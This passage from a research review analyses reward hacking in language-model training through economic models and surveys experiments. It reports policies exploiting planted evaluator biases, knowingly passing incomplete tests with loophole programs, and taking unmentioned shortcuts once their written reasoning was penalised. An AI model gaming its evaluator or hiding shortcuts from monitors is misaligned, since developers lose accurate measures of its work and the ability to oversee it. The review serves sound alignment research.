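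Adverse selection would lower the average value of answers with the same score. In the example of a judge and 100 answers, the share of accepted answers that were correct fell from 86% to 60%. If all 100 answers had been to one prompt, selection by score could not have caused the fall. Across many prompts, it could have caused some of the fall, because it adds accepted answers mainly on prompts where the judge used to reject most answers. These tend to be hard prompts, where more of the accepted answers are wrong. A test for adverse selection therefore has to compare answers to the same prompt. This test is an inference from the definitions and would require a trusted measure of V.

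Training does more than select answers by score. Best-of-n sampling starts afresh with every prompt, but training changes the policy's weights, so a trick that worked on one prompt becomes more likely on thousands of others. Two answers with the same score may differ greatly in how easily the policy can learn to repeat them. After enough training, the weights contain information about the evaluator's errors, even if the policy couldn't describe those errors.

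A common classification of Goodhart's law helps to place these stages. In the regressional form, R is V plus unrelated noise, so the highest-scoring answer is overrated but still the best one to choose. This form fits best-of-n sampling with a good evaluator, and often early training. The extremal form applies when optimization reaches answers unlike those on which R and V were correlated. It fits overoptimization, including the heavily trained summarizers whose scores became anti-correlated with human preference. In the adversarial form, someone with their own goal uses knowledge of how the measure works to score well on it. This form is the closest to informed trading, but it fits a policy only if the policy has learned what its evaluator checks.

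### Moral hazard

Economists distinguish adverse selection, which comes from hidden information, from moral hazard, which comes from hidden actions. A driver who takes less care because the insurer will pay for an accident is a standard example of moral hazard. Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that reward hacking is a form of moral hazard. They adapt a 1991 model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (the Milgrom of the dealer model) in which workers shift their effort towards the tasks their employer can measure.

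The argument rests on five axioms. An output has several qualities, N in total, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The policy responds to the evaluation and has limited effort to divide among the qualities. The fifth axiom is that when a policy uses tools, such as a search engine, each tool adds at least one quality that needs checking, and so does some fraction of the pairs of tools, because one tool's output may be the wrong input for another.

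Let w be the weight that the developer puts on a quality and r the weight that the reward puts on it. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the reward drives the policy's behaviour, as opposed to goals that it already shares with the developer. The distortion index of a quality is the policy's effective weight on it divided by the developer's:

D = λ(r/w) + (1 − λ) if the evaluation covers the quality, and

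D = 1 − λ if it doesn't.

Wang and Huang proved, from the first four axioms and some standard assumptions about effort, that the policy never puts more effort into an unmeasured quality than would be best for the developer, and that the output is worth less than it could have been. The proof does not depend on the training method.

Suppose that a developer cares equally about accuracy, brevity and pleasing the user, that λ is 0.5, and that each quality grows with the square root of the effort put into it. The reward gives double weight to pleasing the user, the right weight to accuracy and no weight to brevity. The distortion indices are then 1.5, 1 and 0.5. Effort is proportional to their squares, so 64% goes into pleasing the user, 29% into accuracy and 7% into brevity, instead of a third into each. The output is worth about 7% less than it would be with an even split.

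The model's main practical attraction is that a developer can estimate these indices before deploying a policy. An index above 1 does not always mean that a measured quality gets too much effort, although Wang and Huang say it does, because all the qualities draw on the same budget. With indices of 3, 1.1 and 0.5, the second quality would get only 12% of the effort. The ranking of the indices is therefore a safer guide than the cutoff at 1.

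The cleaning robot that earned reward only for the attic is a clear case of moral hazard. It neglects the other rooms because cleaning them earns no reward, and it doesn't need to know anything that the householder doesn't. The moral hazard model fits less well when a judge accepts a wrong answer as correct. In its equations, the evaluation accurately measures every quality it covers, so hacking consists of neglecting some qualities and overdoing others. Adverse selection is the better description when the evaluator is meant to measure the right thing but mismeasures it for some outputs.

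These accounts also differ on what to expect from stronger policies. Wang and Huang model a more capable policy as having more effort to allocate. In the square-root example, it would divide the larger total in the same proportions, so every quality would improve and the loss would stay at 7%. Informed traders, by contrast, do more damage as their information improves. Wang and Huang conjecture something similar for policies. Beyond some level of capability, a policy would gain more from making its outputs hard to evaluate than from making them better, and further capability could then leave the developer worse off. They give a partial argument for this threshold but no proof.

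Wang and Huang prove a lower bound on the number of qualities to check, which grows with the number of tools. If half of all pairs of tools interact, 5 tools create at least 10 qualities and 50 tools create more than 660. A developer who can check one quality per tool would cover half of them in the first case and under 8% in the second. Wang and Huang propose testing this by giving the same model more tools and measuring the qualities that the evaluation leaves out, but they report no experiments.

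Wang and Huang go too far in arguing that a single overall score covers only one dimension of quality, however sophisticated the evaluator. Wahi points out that one number can rank outputs perfectly for a given task. Even in Wang and Huang's own model, a score that added up all the qualities with the developer's weights would cause no distortion.

### How long a planted bias goes unnoticed

An informed trader takes a mispriced offer as soon as it appears. The policies in CHERRL were much slower. Wang and colleagues tried four planted biases on each of two tasks. In six of the eight combinations, the policy began exploiting the bias after 68 to 478 steps, and in the other two it never did so during training.

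| Planted bias | Task | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Instruction following | 0.53 | 478 |
| Output format | Instruction following | 0.86 | 301 |
| Particular words | Instruction following | 1.09 | 116 |
| Self-praise | Medical questions | 0.57 | 460 |
| Particular words | Medical questions | 0.91 | 91 |
| Blessing phrases | Medical questions | 1.02 | 68 |

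The odds ratio is the odds that a good answer has the planted feature divided by the odds that a poor answer has it, measured over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. Within each task, the lower the ratio, the longer the policy took to find the exploit. Six runs of one small model are not much evidence, but the pattern agrees with the covariance formula. A feature becomes more common according to its covariance with R, which includes its covariance with V. A feature that tends to appear in good answers therefore spreads as the answers improve, which can lead the policy to the exploit.

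Lack of ability can't explain most of the delay. Qwen3-4B praised its own answer in 95% of trials when Wang and colleagues asked it to, yet for more than 450 training steps it almost never earned the half-point bonus for doing so. It had to discover the bonus by chance, after which exploitation usually spread quickly. The exception was the format bias, and the required format was also the feature the model produced least reliably on request, with a success rate of 66%.

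### Policies that model their evaluator

To look for signs of knowledge in their coding models, Beigi and colleagues showed them a fixed set of programs at intervals during training. They asked the models whether each program was correct, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and how it could pass such tests without being correct. Two other language models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The researchers named the combined ability PRIME, after the initials of their paper's title.

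The three abilities emerged in the same order as the questions, at around steps 27, 47 and 103. Sustained hacking began at around step 164. By then, at least a quarter of the policy's own programs were passing most of the incomplete tests and almost none of the full tests.

The grades depended on how clear and specific a reply was, so a confident mistake could also earn a high grade. The policy's reasoning about a set of incorrect programs that all used a loophole provides stronger evidence. At step 40, it treated 82% of them as correct and acknowledged that 11% were wrong. By step 200, it treated 14% as correct and acknowledged that 74% were wrong. In one example, the policy first used a loophole because it believed the loophole solved the problem. A hundred steps later, it used the same loophole while noting that the program didn't do the task but would pass the tests. It had found the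 loophole by search and only later became something like an informed seller, who knows that V is low and R is high.

This knowledge helped to predict later hacking. The PRIME score is the share of loophole-using programs for which all three replies earn a grade of at least 4. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of the policy's programs were hacks, the hack rate twenty steps later was 5% for those with low PRIME scores and 37% for those with high scores.

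Beigi and colleagues then changed the evaluator partway through training, without telling the policy. When they closed two of the three loopholes, hacking moved to the one that remained. The policy's ability to explain that loophole rose 12 to 17 steps before its use did. When they switched to the full tests, the hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, but the PRIME score barely moved. After 80 steps with the full tests, they brought back the flawed ones, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. In this respect the policy resembles a trader who stays out of the market while prices are fair but can still recognize a bad price.

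Smaller models learned much less about their evaluator:

| Model size (parameters) | PRIME score after training | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.10 | 8% |
| 7 billion | 0.62 | 48% |
| 14 billion | 0.78 | 65% |

Beigi and colleagues describe this as a threshold, though three sizes are too few to distinguish a threshold from a steep slope. Models also don't always use what they know. Llama 3 8B Instruct, from another model family, had the highest PRIME score in these comparisons, at 0.82, but a hack rate of only 48%.

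To test whether the knowledge contributes to hacking, the researchers suppressed the patterns of internal activity associated with it. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy in a setting without an evaluator hardly changed. The policy also produced more programs that failed even the incomplete tests, so the intervention affected more than cheating. All the experiments used programming tasks with planted loopholes, and two of the three questions told the policy that a limited evaluator might exist. The results show that a policy can become informed in this way, but not how often this happens without planted loopholes.

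### Hidden shortcuts

If a policy writes out its reasoning before it answers, a developer may be able to see that it is taking a shortcut, and may want to penalize that reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which such a penalty applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

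If a dealer charged more to anyone who admitted to having inside information, traders would soon stop admitting it, and informed orders would look like all the others. Kyle's insider conceals its trades deliberately, but the model in Google's run needn't have intended to hide anything. The penalty made reasoning that mentioned a shortcut less likely, while the model could still earn the reward by taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

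Written reasoning can be incomplete even without such a penalty. Beigi and colleagues compared their policy's reasoning with its answers to direct questions and found that the reasoning left out about a third of the understanding of loopholes shown in the answers.

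## How fast should exploitation grow with the capability gap, in theory?

Kyle's insider earns more when the market makers are more uncertain about a share's value, and Kyle's formulas give the amount. A similar calculation for a policy and a frozen evaluator suggests that exploitation depends on the size of the evaluator's errors and, separately, on how much information the policy has about them, rather than on the capability gap, meaning the difference in skill between the two.

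### Normally distributed errors

Suppose that, across the reference policy's answers to a prompt, V and e are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviations σV and σe. A developer trains the policy on R = V + e, with KL penalty coefficient β, until it reaches the optimum.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof that, at the optimum, the probability of each answer y is proportional to π0(y) · exp(R(y)/β). Raising the probability of y changes the objective at a rate of R(y) − β[log(π(y)/π0(y)) + 1]. This rate must be the same for every answer, because otherwise moving probability from one answer to another would raise the objective. The logarithm therefore equals R(y)/β plus a constant.

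Multiplying a normal distribution by exp(x/β) raises its mean by its variance divided by β and leaves its shape alone. Since exp(R/β) is exp(V/β) times exp(e/β), value and error shift separately:

rise in average value = σV²/β

rise in average error = σe²/β

KL divergence from π0 = (σV² + σe²)/(2β²).

These are the covariance formulas for small moves away from π0, but for normal distributions they hold exactly at any β. The rise in average error is the exploitation loss, and *Privacy Without Regret* derives the same expression for it. The remaining formulas for policies and their predictions are inferences from combining this result with Kyle's model, not published findings.

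If the developer sets a KL budget K and lets β adjust, the third formula fixes β, and

exploitation loss = σe²√(2K) / √(σV² + σe²).

The rise in average value is the same expression with σV² in the numerator. Both grow with the square root of K, so the first nat adds as much to each as the next three combined. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites work by Gao and colleagues for the same square-root relation between KL divergence and gains in true reward.

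With σV = 1, the formulas give these results:

| σe | Loss at β = 1 | Value gain at β = 1 | Loss at K = 2 | Value gain at K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 3.58 | 0.89 |

At a fixed penalty, doubling the evaluator's typical error, σe, quadruples the loss and doesn't affect the value gained. At a fixed budget, raising σe from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the loss by 3.2, and the value gained shrinks because errors take up more of the budget, leaving fewer nats for real improvement. The loss at a fixed budget is nearly quadratic in σe when errors are small compared with σV, and nearly linear when they are large.

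### Quadratic and linear losses

Kyle's model contains both the quadratic and the linear law. If price impact λ stays fixed, the insider's average profit is Σ0/(4λ), which is quadratic in the market makers' uncertainty (the standard deviation √Σ0). If the market makers adjust λ, the profit is ½√(Σ0σu²), which is linear. *Informed Trading model with quantum walks* (2026) writes the two as a single equation because they are equal at Kyle's equilibrium, but they give different profits if Σ0 changes and λ does not.

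The KL penalty limits the policy much as price impact limits the insider. The insider's gain grows in proportion to the order, while the cost of moving the price grows with the order's square. Likewise, the policy's gain from moving towards overrated answers grows in proportion to the move, while the KL penalty grows with the move's square. Setting β = 2λ makes the two problems identical. But price impact also reduces the market makers' loss on each share, whereas the KL penalty is only a term in the training objective, so the developer recovers nothing from it.

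A developer who keeps β fixed and freezes the evaluator faces the quadratic law. One possible adjustment is to reprice the answers. In the normal model, the expected value of an answer with score R is

R · σV² / (σV² + σe²),

so the regret-free score is 0.8R when σe is 0.5 and 0.5R when σe is 1. However far the policy then moves, its average regret-free score equals its average value. Training of this kind changes how often each score occurs, but not the average value of the answers that earn it.

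Shrinking every score by the same factor doesn't change which answers rank highest, though. It has the same effect on the policy as a larger β. With σe = 1 and β = 1, it halves both the exploitation loss and the value gained. At a fixed KL budget, shrinking the scores doesn't change the policy, and the only benefit is that the developer no longer overestimates the policy.

The developer could also raise β in proportion to σe, as Kyle's market makers raise λ. The loss σe²/β then becomes linear in σe. *Privacy Without Regret* gives a reason to do this. It compares a policy with some better policy π* and bounds the shortfall in value, ignoring a term that vanishes with enough samples, by

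βC + σe²/β + σe√C.

Here the coverage coefficient C is the average of π*/π0 over answers drawn from π*. If π* draws only on the best 1% of π0's answers, each of them is 100 times as likely under π* as under π0, so C is 100. Raising β lets fewer errors through but wastes more good answers. The two losses balance at β = σe/√C, where the bound is 3σe√C, or 30σe in this example.

No method of choosing among π0's answers by their scores can escape the linear law in every case. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any such method, there is some case in which the shortfall is at least σe√C/4, which is 2.5σe here. This bound describes the worst case, however. In the normal model, a smaller β always gives a higher average value, so the developer would have no reason to raise β.

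Both adjustments require the developer to know σe. Kyle's market makers know how uncertain they are and how much noise trading to expect, and they also see the total order. *The Privacy Subsidy* (2026), a second paper by Nakamura, analyzes what happens when they see the total less accurately. In the earlier example, the share's value has a standard deviation of $10, the noise orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares, and the insider makes $5,000 on average. If a privacy system adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1,732 shares to the total that the market makers see, price impact halves, because that total is now less informative about the share's value. The insider's average profit doubles to $10,000, of which the noise traders pay $2,500 and the market makers $7,500.

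As blurring increases, price impact falls and the insider's profit grows without limit. A frozen evaluator is the extreme case because it has no price impact, so only something outside the evaluator, such as a KL budget or the end of training, limits the loss.

### Error and knowledge multiply

Kyle's insider knows exactly what the share is worth. If the trader instead has only a signal whose correlation with the mispricing is ρ, its best estimate of the mispricing has a variance of ρ²Σ0, and it can trade only on that estimate. At a fixed price impact λ, its average profit is ρ²Σ0/(4λ), so a trader with a correlation of 0.5 makes a quarter of what the fully informed insider would. *Flexible Information Acquisition in the Kyle Model* (2026) describes the same effect for a trader choosing what information to buy: a more precise signal makes its estimates vary more, which raises its potential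 profit.

A trained policy has a similar limitation. Best-of-n sampling reads every answer's score before choosing, but a trained policy writes one answer and has to rely on what its weights contain about which answers score well. Let ρ be the correlation between the evaluator's errors and whatever estimate of them the policy's weights amount to, and let κ be the corresponding correlation for value. If the policy can shift probability only according to these estimates, and the two are independent, then

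rise in average value = κ²σV²/β

exploitation loss = ρ²σe²/β.

Halving the policy's information about the errors therefore reduces the loss as much as halving the errors, and if either is zero there is no loss. No single measure of the gap between policy and evaluator can determine the loss, because the same gap can arise from many combinations of ρ and σe.

Skill at the task is also different from skill at exploiting the evaluator. Take σV = σe = 1 and a KL budget of 2 nats. A policy with κ = ρ = 0.5 has an exploitation loss of 0.71. If it gets better at the task, so that κ rises to 1, the loss falls to 0.45 because real improvement takes up more of the budget. If it also gets better at exploiting the evaluator, so that ρ rises to 1 as well, the loss is 1.41. A stronger policy can therefore exploit its evaluator less or more than a weaker one. In *SpecBench* (2026), a test of coding agents,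 stronger models tended to exploit the visible tests less.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested a product of this general kind. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems, with other language models as judges. Some of these judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 such patterns, the researchers measured before training how often the small model produced it and how often the judge accepted it. A pattern's exposure is the product of these two rates and the number of answers per training step. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that makes up 4% of answers and passes 30% of the time has an exposure of 3.1, while one that makes up 0.3% and passes 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.7.

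Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that pattern in six of these runs, and how often the policy produced each pattern identified it in two. Six further runs used just two planted patterns, chosen so that the policy produced one more often but the judge accepted the other more often. Exposure correctly identified which pattern the policy exploited first in all six.

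Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model fitted any of the patterns, so Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns in an earlier round of fine-tuning. How often a policy produces a pattern also doesn't measure how much information the policy has about the judge. The experiment supports the idea that a loophole's danger is the product of a property of the judge and a property of the policy, but it doesn't test ρ²σe².

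In a direct test, the capability gap poorly predicted how soon a policy would fool its judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics against judges of various sizes. Wang measured a judge's skill by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, and defined the capability gap as the log-odds of the AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. The gap was 2.40 in the judge's favour for the smaller policy and a judge with 3 billion parameters, and 1.49 for the larger policy and a judge with 7 billion. If the gap set the pace, the smaller policy should have taken at least as long to fool its judge as the larger one did, but it fooled its judge 3.5 times sooner, and more thoroughly. A second pair of comparisons went the same way, although 12 combinations of policy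 and judge were too few to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's skill.

### When more skill stops mattering

Exploitation loss reaches its maximum of σe²/β when the correlation ρ reaches 1. The policy then knows the evaluator's errors as well as possible, so further skill adds nothing. Raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.6 quadruples the loss, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds only 23%. Exploitation of a given evaluator should therefore level off as policies learn more about it, with a maximum that depends on the evaluator.

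Wang's results fit this loosely. Judges with a higher AUC tended to end up accepting a smaller share of wrong answers, after adjusting for the share they accepted at the start (rank correlation −0.69). But the study used small policies and did not measure what information they had about their judges.

The levelling off also assumes that the evaluator scores the same kind of answers when the policy is stronger. But σe describes errors on π0's answers, and a stronger model starts from a different π0. Four of Wang's judges graded answers from both policies before training, and all four were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from the larger policy. The 3-billion-parameter judge's AUC was 0.84 for the smaller policy and 0.81 for the larger. So σe may keep rising from one generation of policies to the next even if ρ has reached its limit. It would rise further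 if, as Wang and Huang conjecture, sufficiently capable policies start making their outputs harder to evaluate.

### The cost of a longer freeze

Without a KL penalty, training has no optimum to stop at. In an idealized version, each answer's probability grows at a rate equal to its score minus the average score. After time t, the policy is proportional to π0 · exp(tR), so t takes the place of 1/β. The exploitation loss is then σe²t, which grows steadily as long as the evaluator stays frozen.

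If the policy is also learning about the evaluator, the loss accelerates, because it grows at a rate of ρ²σe² and learning raises ρ. Suppose σe is 1 and ρ rises steadily from 0 to 1 over ten units of training. The loss is 0.4 after five units, 3.3 after ten and 13.3 after twenty, so a short trial run would give the developer little warning of the later losses. A KL penalty eventually stops the growth, when the loss reaches σe²/β.

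*The Value of Information* (2026) restates Kyle's result for continuous trading, in which the insider's total gain is the standard deviation of the share's value multiplied by that of the noise orders. In the example with $10 and 1,000 shares, that comes to $10,000, only twice what the insider makes in a single auction. Each trade moves the price closer to the true value, until the insider has nothing left to exploit. A frozen evaluator does not adjust in this way, so it overrates the thousandth use of a trick exactly as much as the first.

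Time should matter for rare loopholes too. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, the step at which exploitation began was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. By then, the patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded answers. If that relation holds in longer runs, a pattern with a tenth of the exposure would take about ten times as long to appear, so a loophole that looks harmless after 300 steps could surface after 3,000. Problem difficulty mattered as well as the number of rewards. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where the training method gave an accepted exploit about 2.6 times as much weight because few other answers to the same problem earned a reward.

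For checks that only pass or fail an answer, Moya and colleagues found a way in which exploitation can feed on itself. Let p be the share of answers that pass and q the share of passing answers that are wrong. Correctness falls while the score rises whenever

p · (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of increase of p).

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, for instance, a rise of 0.01 in the pass rate adds 0.007 to the share of correct answers, and a rise of about 0.012 in q cancels that gain. The formula for the growth of q contains a term proportional to q, because wrong answers that pass contribute to the next update in proportion to their numbers. Another term can counteract this growth if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour them over exploits. A growing share of exploits therefore contributes to further growth but doesn't guarantee it.

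### How true value can fall

In the normal model correctness never falls. Average value rises by σV²/β, however small β is, so overoptimization is impossible.

Letting V and e be correlated doesn't change this much. If they are jointly normal, the covariance formulas still hold at every β, so average value either rises throughout or falls throughout as β grows. It falls only if the covariance between V and e is below −σV², which can't happen when errors vary less than value does. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, found the same pattern when selecting every outcome whose score exceeds a threshold. If goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more, raising the threshold keeps raising the goal. They call this benign, even though the score becomes less and less useful for ranking the outcomes that pass.

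Overoptimization requires the errors to follow a different pattern among the highest scores. Suppose one answer in a million is an exploit that scores 10 but is worth −5, and the rest follow the normal model with σV = 1 and σe = 0.5.

| β | Share of answers that are exploits | Average score | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.35 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 9% | 2.34 | 0.68 |
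| 0.7 | 31% | 4.32 | −0.56 |

As β falls, the score keeps rising, but value peaks near β = 1 and then collapses. The exploit adds less than 0.1% to the variance of the evaluator's errors on π0's answers, so a developer who measured σe before training would not detect it.

If errors aren't assumed to be normal, σe gives a much weaker bound on the average error after training. *Privacy Without Regret* notes that this error could be as large as σe√C, where C is now the coverage coefficient of the trained policy. In the normal model, C equals exp(2K). With K = 2 and σe = 0.5, the general bound is 3.7, about eight times the 0.45 expected with normal errors.

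Errors can also reduce true value gradually. In another example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the goal has an average of 1, and extreme errors occur mostly where the goal is low. As the minimum score for selection rises, the average goal among the selected outcomes eventually falls towards zero. The errors in that example are also heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that heavy-tailed errors can erase the gains in true value even when a KL penalty limits the policy.

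### A very capable agent with an imperfect proxy

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, drop the distance limit. Their agent knows how its environment works and chooses the strategy that scores highest on a proxy for the designer's true reward. The proxy scores only outcomes, regardless of how the agent brings them about.

They compare the agent with two reference points. The first is the best strategy anyone could choose without knowing anything about the environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained robot that falls over and lies still, for example, is useless but does little harm. The second is an agent that expertly pursues a goal unrelated to the designer's. They expect this agent to be far worse, because it may rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between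 these two levels.

Their first theorem gives the least information about the true reward that the proxy must contain if the agent is to avoid catastrophe on average:

information ≥ D/p.

Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. D is the KL divergence between two weighted coin flips. The first lands heads with probability equal to the safety threshold, and the second with probability equal to the average value achieved under the unrelated goal plus half that value's standard deviation. The division by p arises because any one good outcome may be out of reach, so the proxy has to rank many alternatives correctly.

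If the threshold is 0.5 and the second probability is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million comparisons, which is expensive but possible. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far larger. In their example of a coding agent, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The conclusion that a safe proxy is impractical depends on acceptable outcomes being extraordinarily rare, which the theorem doesn't establish.

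The theorem also assumes that learning the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of any other. Reward models are useful because they often do generalize, and a model that has learned to prefer one clear summary will usually prefer other clear ones. A second theorem allows for groups of outcomes with identical rewards, so that one example reveals the reward of a whole group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may help very little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. They leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work.

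The normal model gives far more optimistic results because a high score remains good evidence of high value, however high it gets. In the setting of Marklund and colleagues, a capable agent chooses the outcome that the proxy ranks highest among those it can reach, and if the proxy has too little information, its ranking provides almost no evidence about whether that outcome is good.

Weak optimization can help in both models. Marklund and colleagues use a KL penalty to keep the agent near the uninformed strategies. They prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law: for any amount of information, however small, some proxy containing no more than that amount improves on the uninformed strategies at some level of optimization pressure, provided that some of those strategies sometimes turn out better than others. The result doesn't guarantee that a particular reward model is such a proxy. The covariance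 formula shows that a slight move away from π0 raises average value whenever the score and the value are positively correlated. For the same reason, a penalty of 1 beats both 2 and 0.7 in the one-in-a-million example.

In all three theorems, the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment, so the proxy is a frozen evaluator. Marklund and colleagues expect that a designer who could revise the objective while watching the agent would need to specify much less in advance.

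## What have experiments found about strong policies and weak evaluators?

The theory makes three predictions that experiments can check. Exploitation should depend on the size of the evaluator's errors and how much information the policy has about them, not on the capability gap. Against any one evaluator, exploitation should level off as policies become fully informed. It should also keep growing as long as the evaluator stays frozen, unless a KL penalty stops it. Researchers rarely measure the errors or the policy's information directly, so most of the evidence comes from varying evaluator size, policy size or training length.

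### Early experiments

The first systematic measurements date from 2022, when models were far weaker than they are now. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because having people rate every answer would have been too expensive. It treated this model's scores as the gold reward and used its preferences to label 100,000 pairs of answers. It then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each of them.

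Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two simple curves fitted the gold reward well:

gold reward = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling

gold reward = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. The team chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000, at about 10 nats.

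The normal model predicts the term a·d, because average value in that model grows with the square root of the KL divergence. The other term makes the curve turn down, so b measures overoptimization. With best-of-n sampling, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b). If a is 1 and b is 0.2, it peaks at 1.25, at a KL divergence of about 6 nats. Halving b doubles the peak and moves it to 25 nats. Larger reward models had a smaller b, and in reinforcement learning b was the only constant that changed with their size.

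One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. A reward model with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from 10 answers, but picked a sentence about a tornado from 1,000. It scored the tornado sentence at 0.90 and the sponge at 0.23, while the gold scores were −0.34 for the tornado sentence and 0.48 for the sponge.

Gao and colleagues also tried a policy with 6 billion parameters. It gave better answers to begin with and gained less from training. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, although they had thought a larger policy might overoptimize much sooner. The difference between the reward model's score and the gold score was also almost the same for both policies. The team tested only two policy sizes, and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could deliberately manipulate a reward model.

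Smaller policies may even be more prone to some errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. In those experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that stronger agents often performed worse on the intended objective. They trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, a government's response to COVID, blood glucose control, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed reward formulas and increased the agents' parameter counts by factors of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine formulas, larger agents earned less true reward, and in four of those five cases the drop was sudden.

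In one traffic simulation, the real goal was a short average commute, but agents were rewarded for a high average speed. Small agents learned to merge a car from a ramp onto a highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents above a certain size stopped the car on the ramp instead. This raised the average speed because the highway traffic no longer had to make room, but the stopped car never reached its destination.

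If an exploit requires a certain level of skill, policies below that level can't use it no matter how long they train. In the formulas, ρ would then jump as policies grow, so exploitation that has leveled off could still rise later.

True reward fell as agents grew in one of the four cases where the formula contained the right goals with the wrong weights, and in four of the five where it measured the wrong thing or measured in the wrong place. In the fifth, a version of Riverraid, the formula rewarded surviving without shooting. Larger agents flew better and passed more checkpoints, so they scored more points in the actual game. With another Riverraid formula, true reward did not fall as agents grew, but it eventually fell with longer training.

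### Twelve combinations of policy and judge

Pan and colleagues used fixed formulas as rewards, so they had no evaluator whose skill they could compare with the agent's. Wang made that comparison in an October 2026 experiment. The two policies, both Qwen2.5 models, solved 33% and 61% of the test problems before reinforcement learning. The judges were Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each judge saw a problem and a proposed solution but not the correct answer, and the reward was its confidence that the solution was right. Training ran for 150 to 250 steps without a KL penalty.

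To measure exploitation, Wang set a threshold for each judge so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions at the start. If F0 is the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted at the start and F is the share it accepts now, then

fooled fraction = (F − F0) / (1 − F0).

The fooled fraction is 0 if the judge accepts no more wrong solutions than it did at first, and 1 if it accepts every wrong solution. For example, the Qwen2.5 judge with 3 billion parameters accepted 27% of the smaller policy's wrong solutions at the start and 86% late in training, which gives a fooled fraction of about 0.8.

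The table lists the judges from most to least skilled by AUC. A larger capability gap favours the judge. The last column is an average over steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUC | Capability gap | Steps to a fooled fraction of 0.3 | Later fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 2.7 | 49 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 1.5 | 45 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 2.4 | 17 | 0.82 |
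| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 2.4 | 23 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 2.3 | 17 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 1.0 | 23 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 1.9 | 19 | 0.83 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 1.9 | 13 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 1.8 | 14 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 0.4 | 18 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 0.4 | 34 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.3 | 17 | 0.97 |

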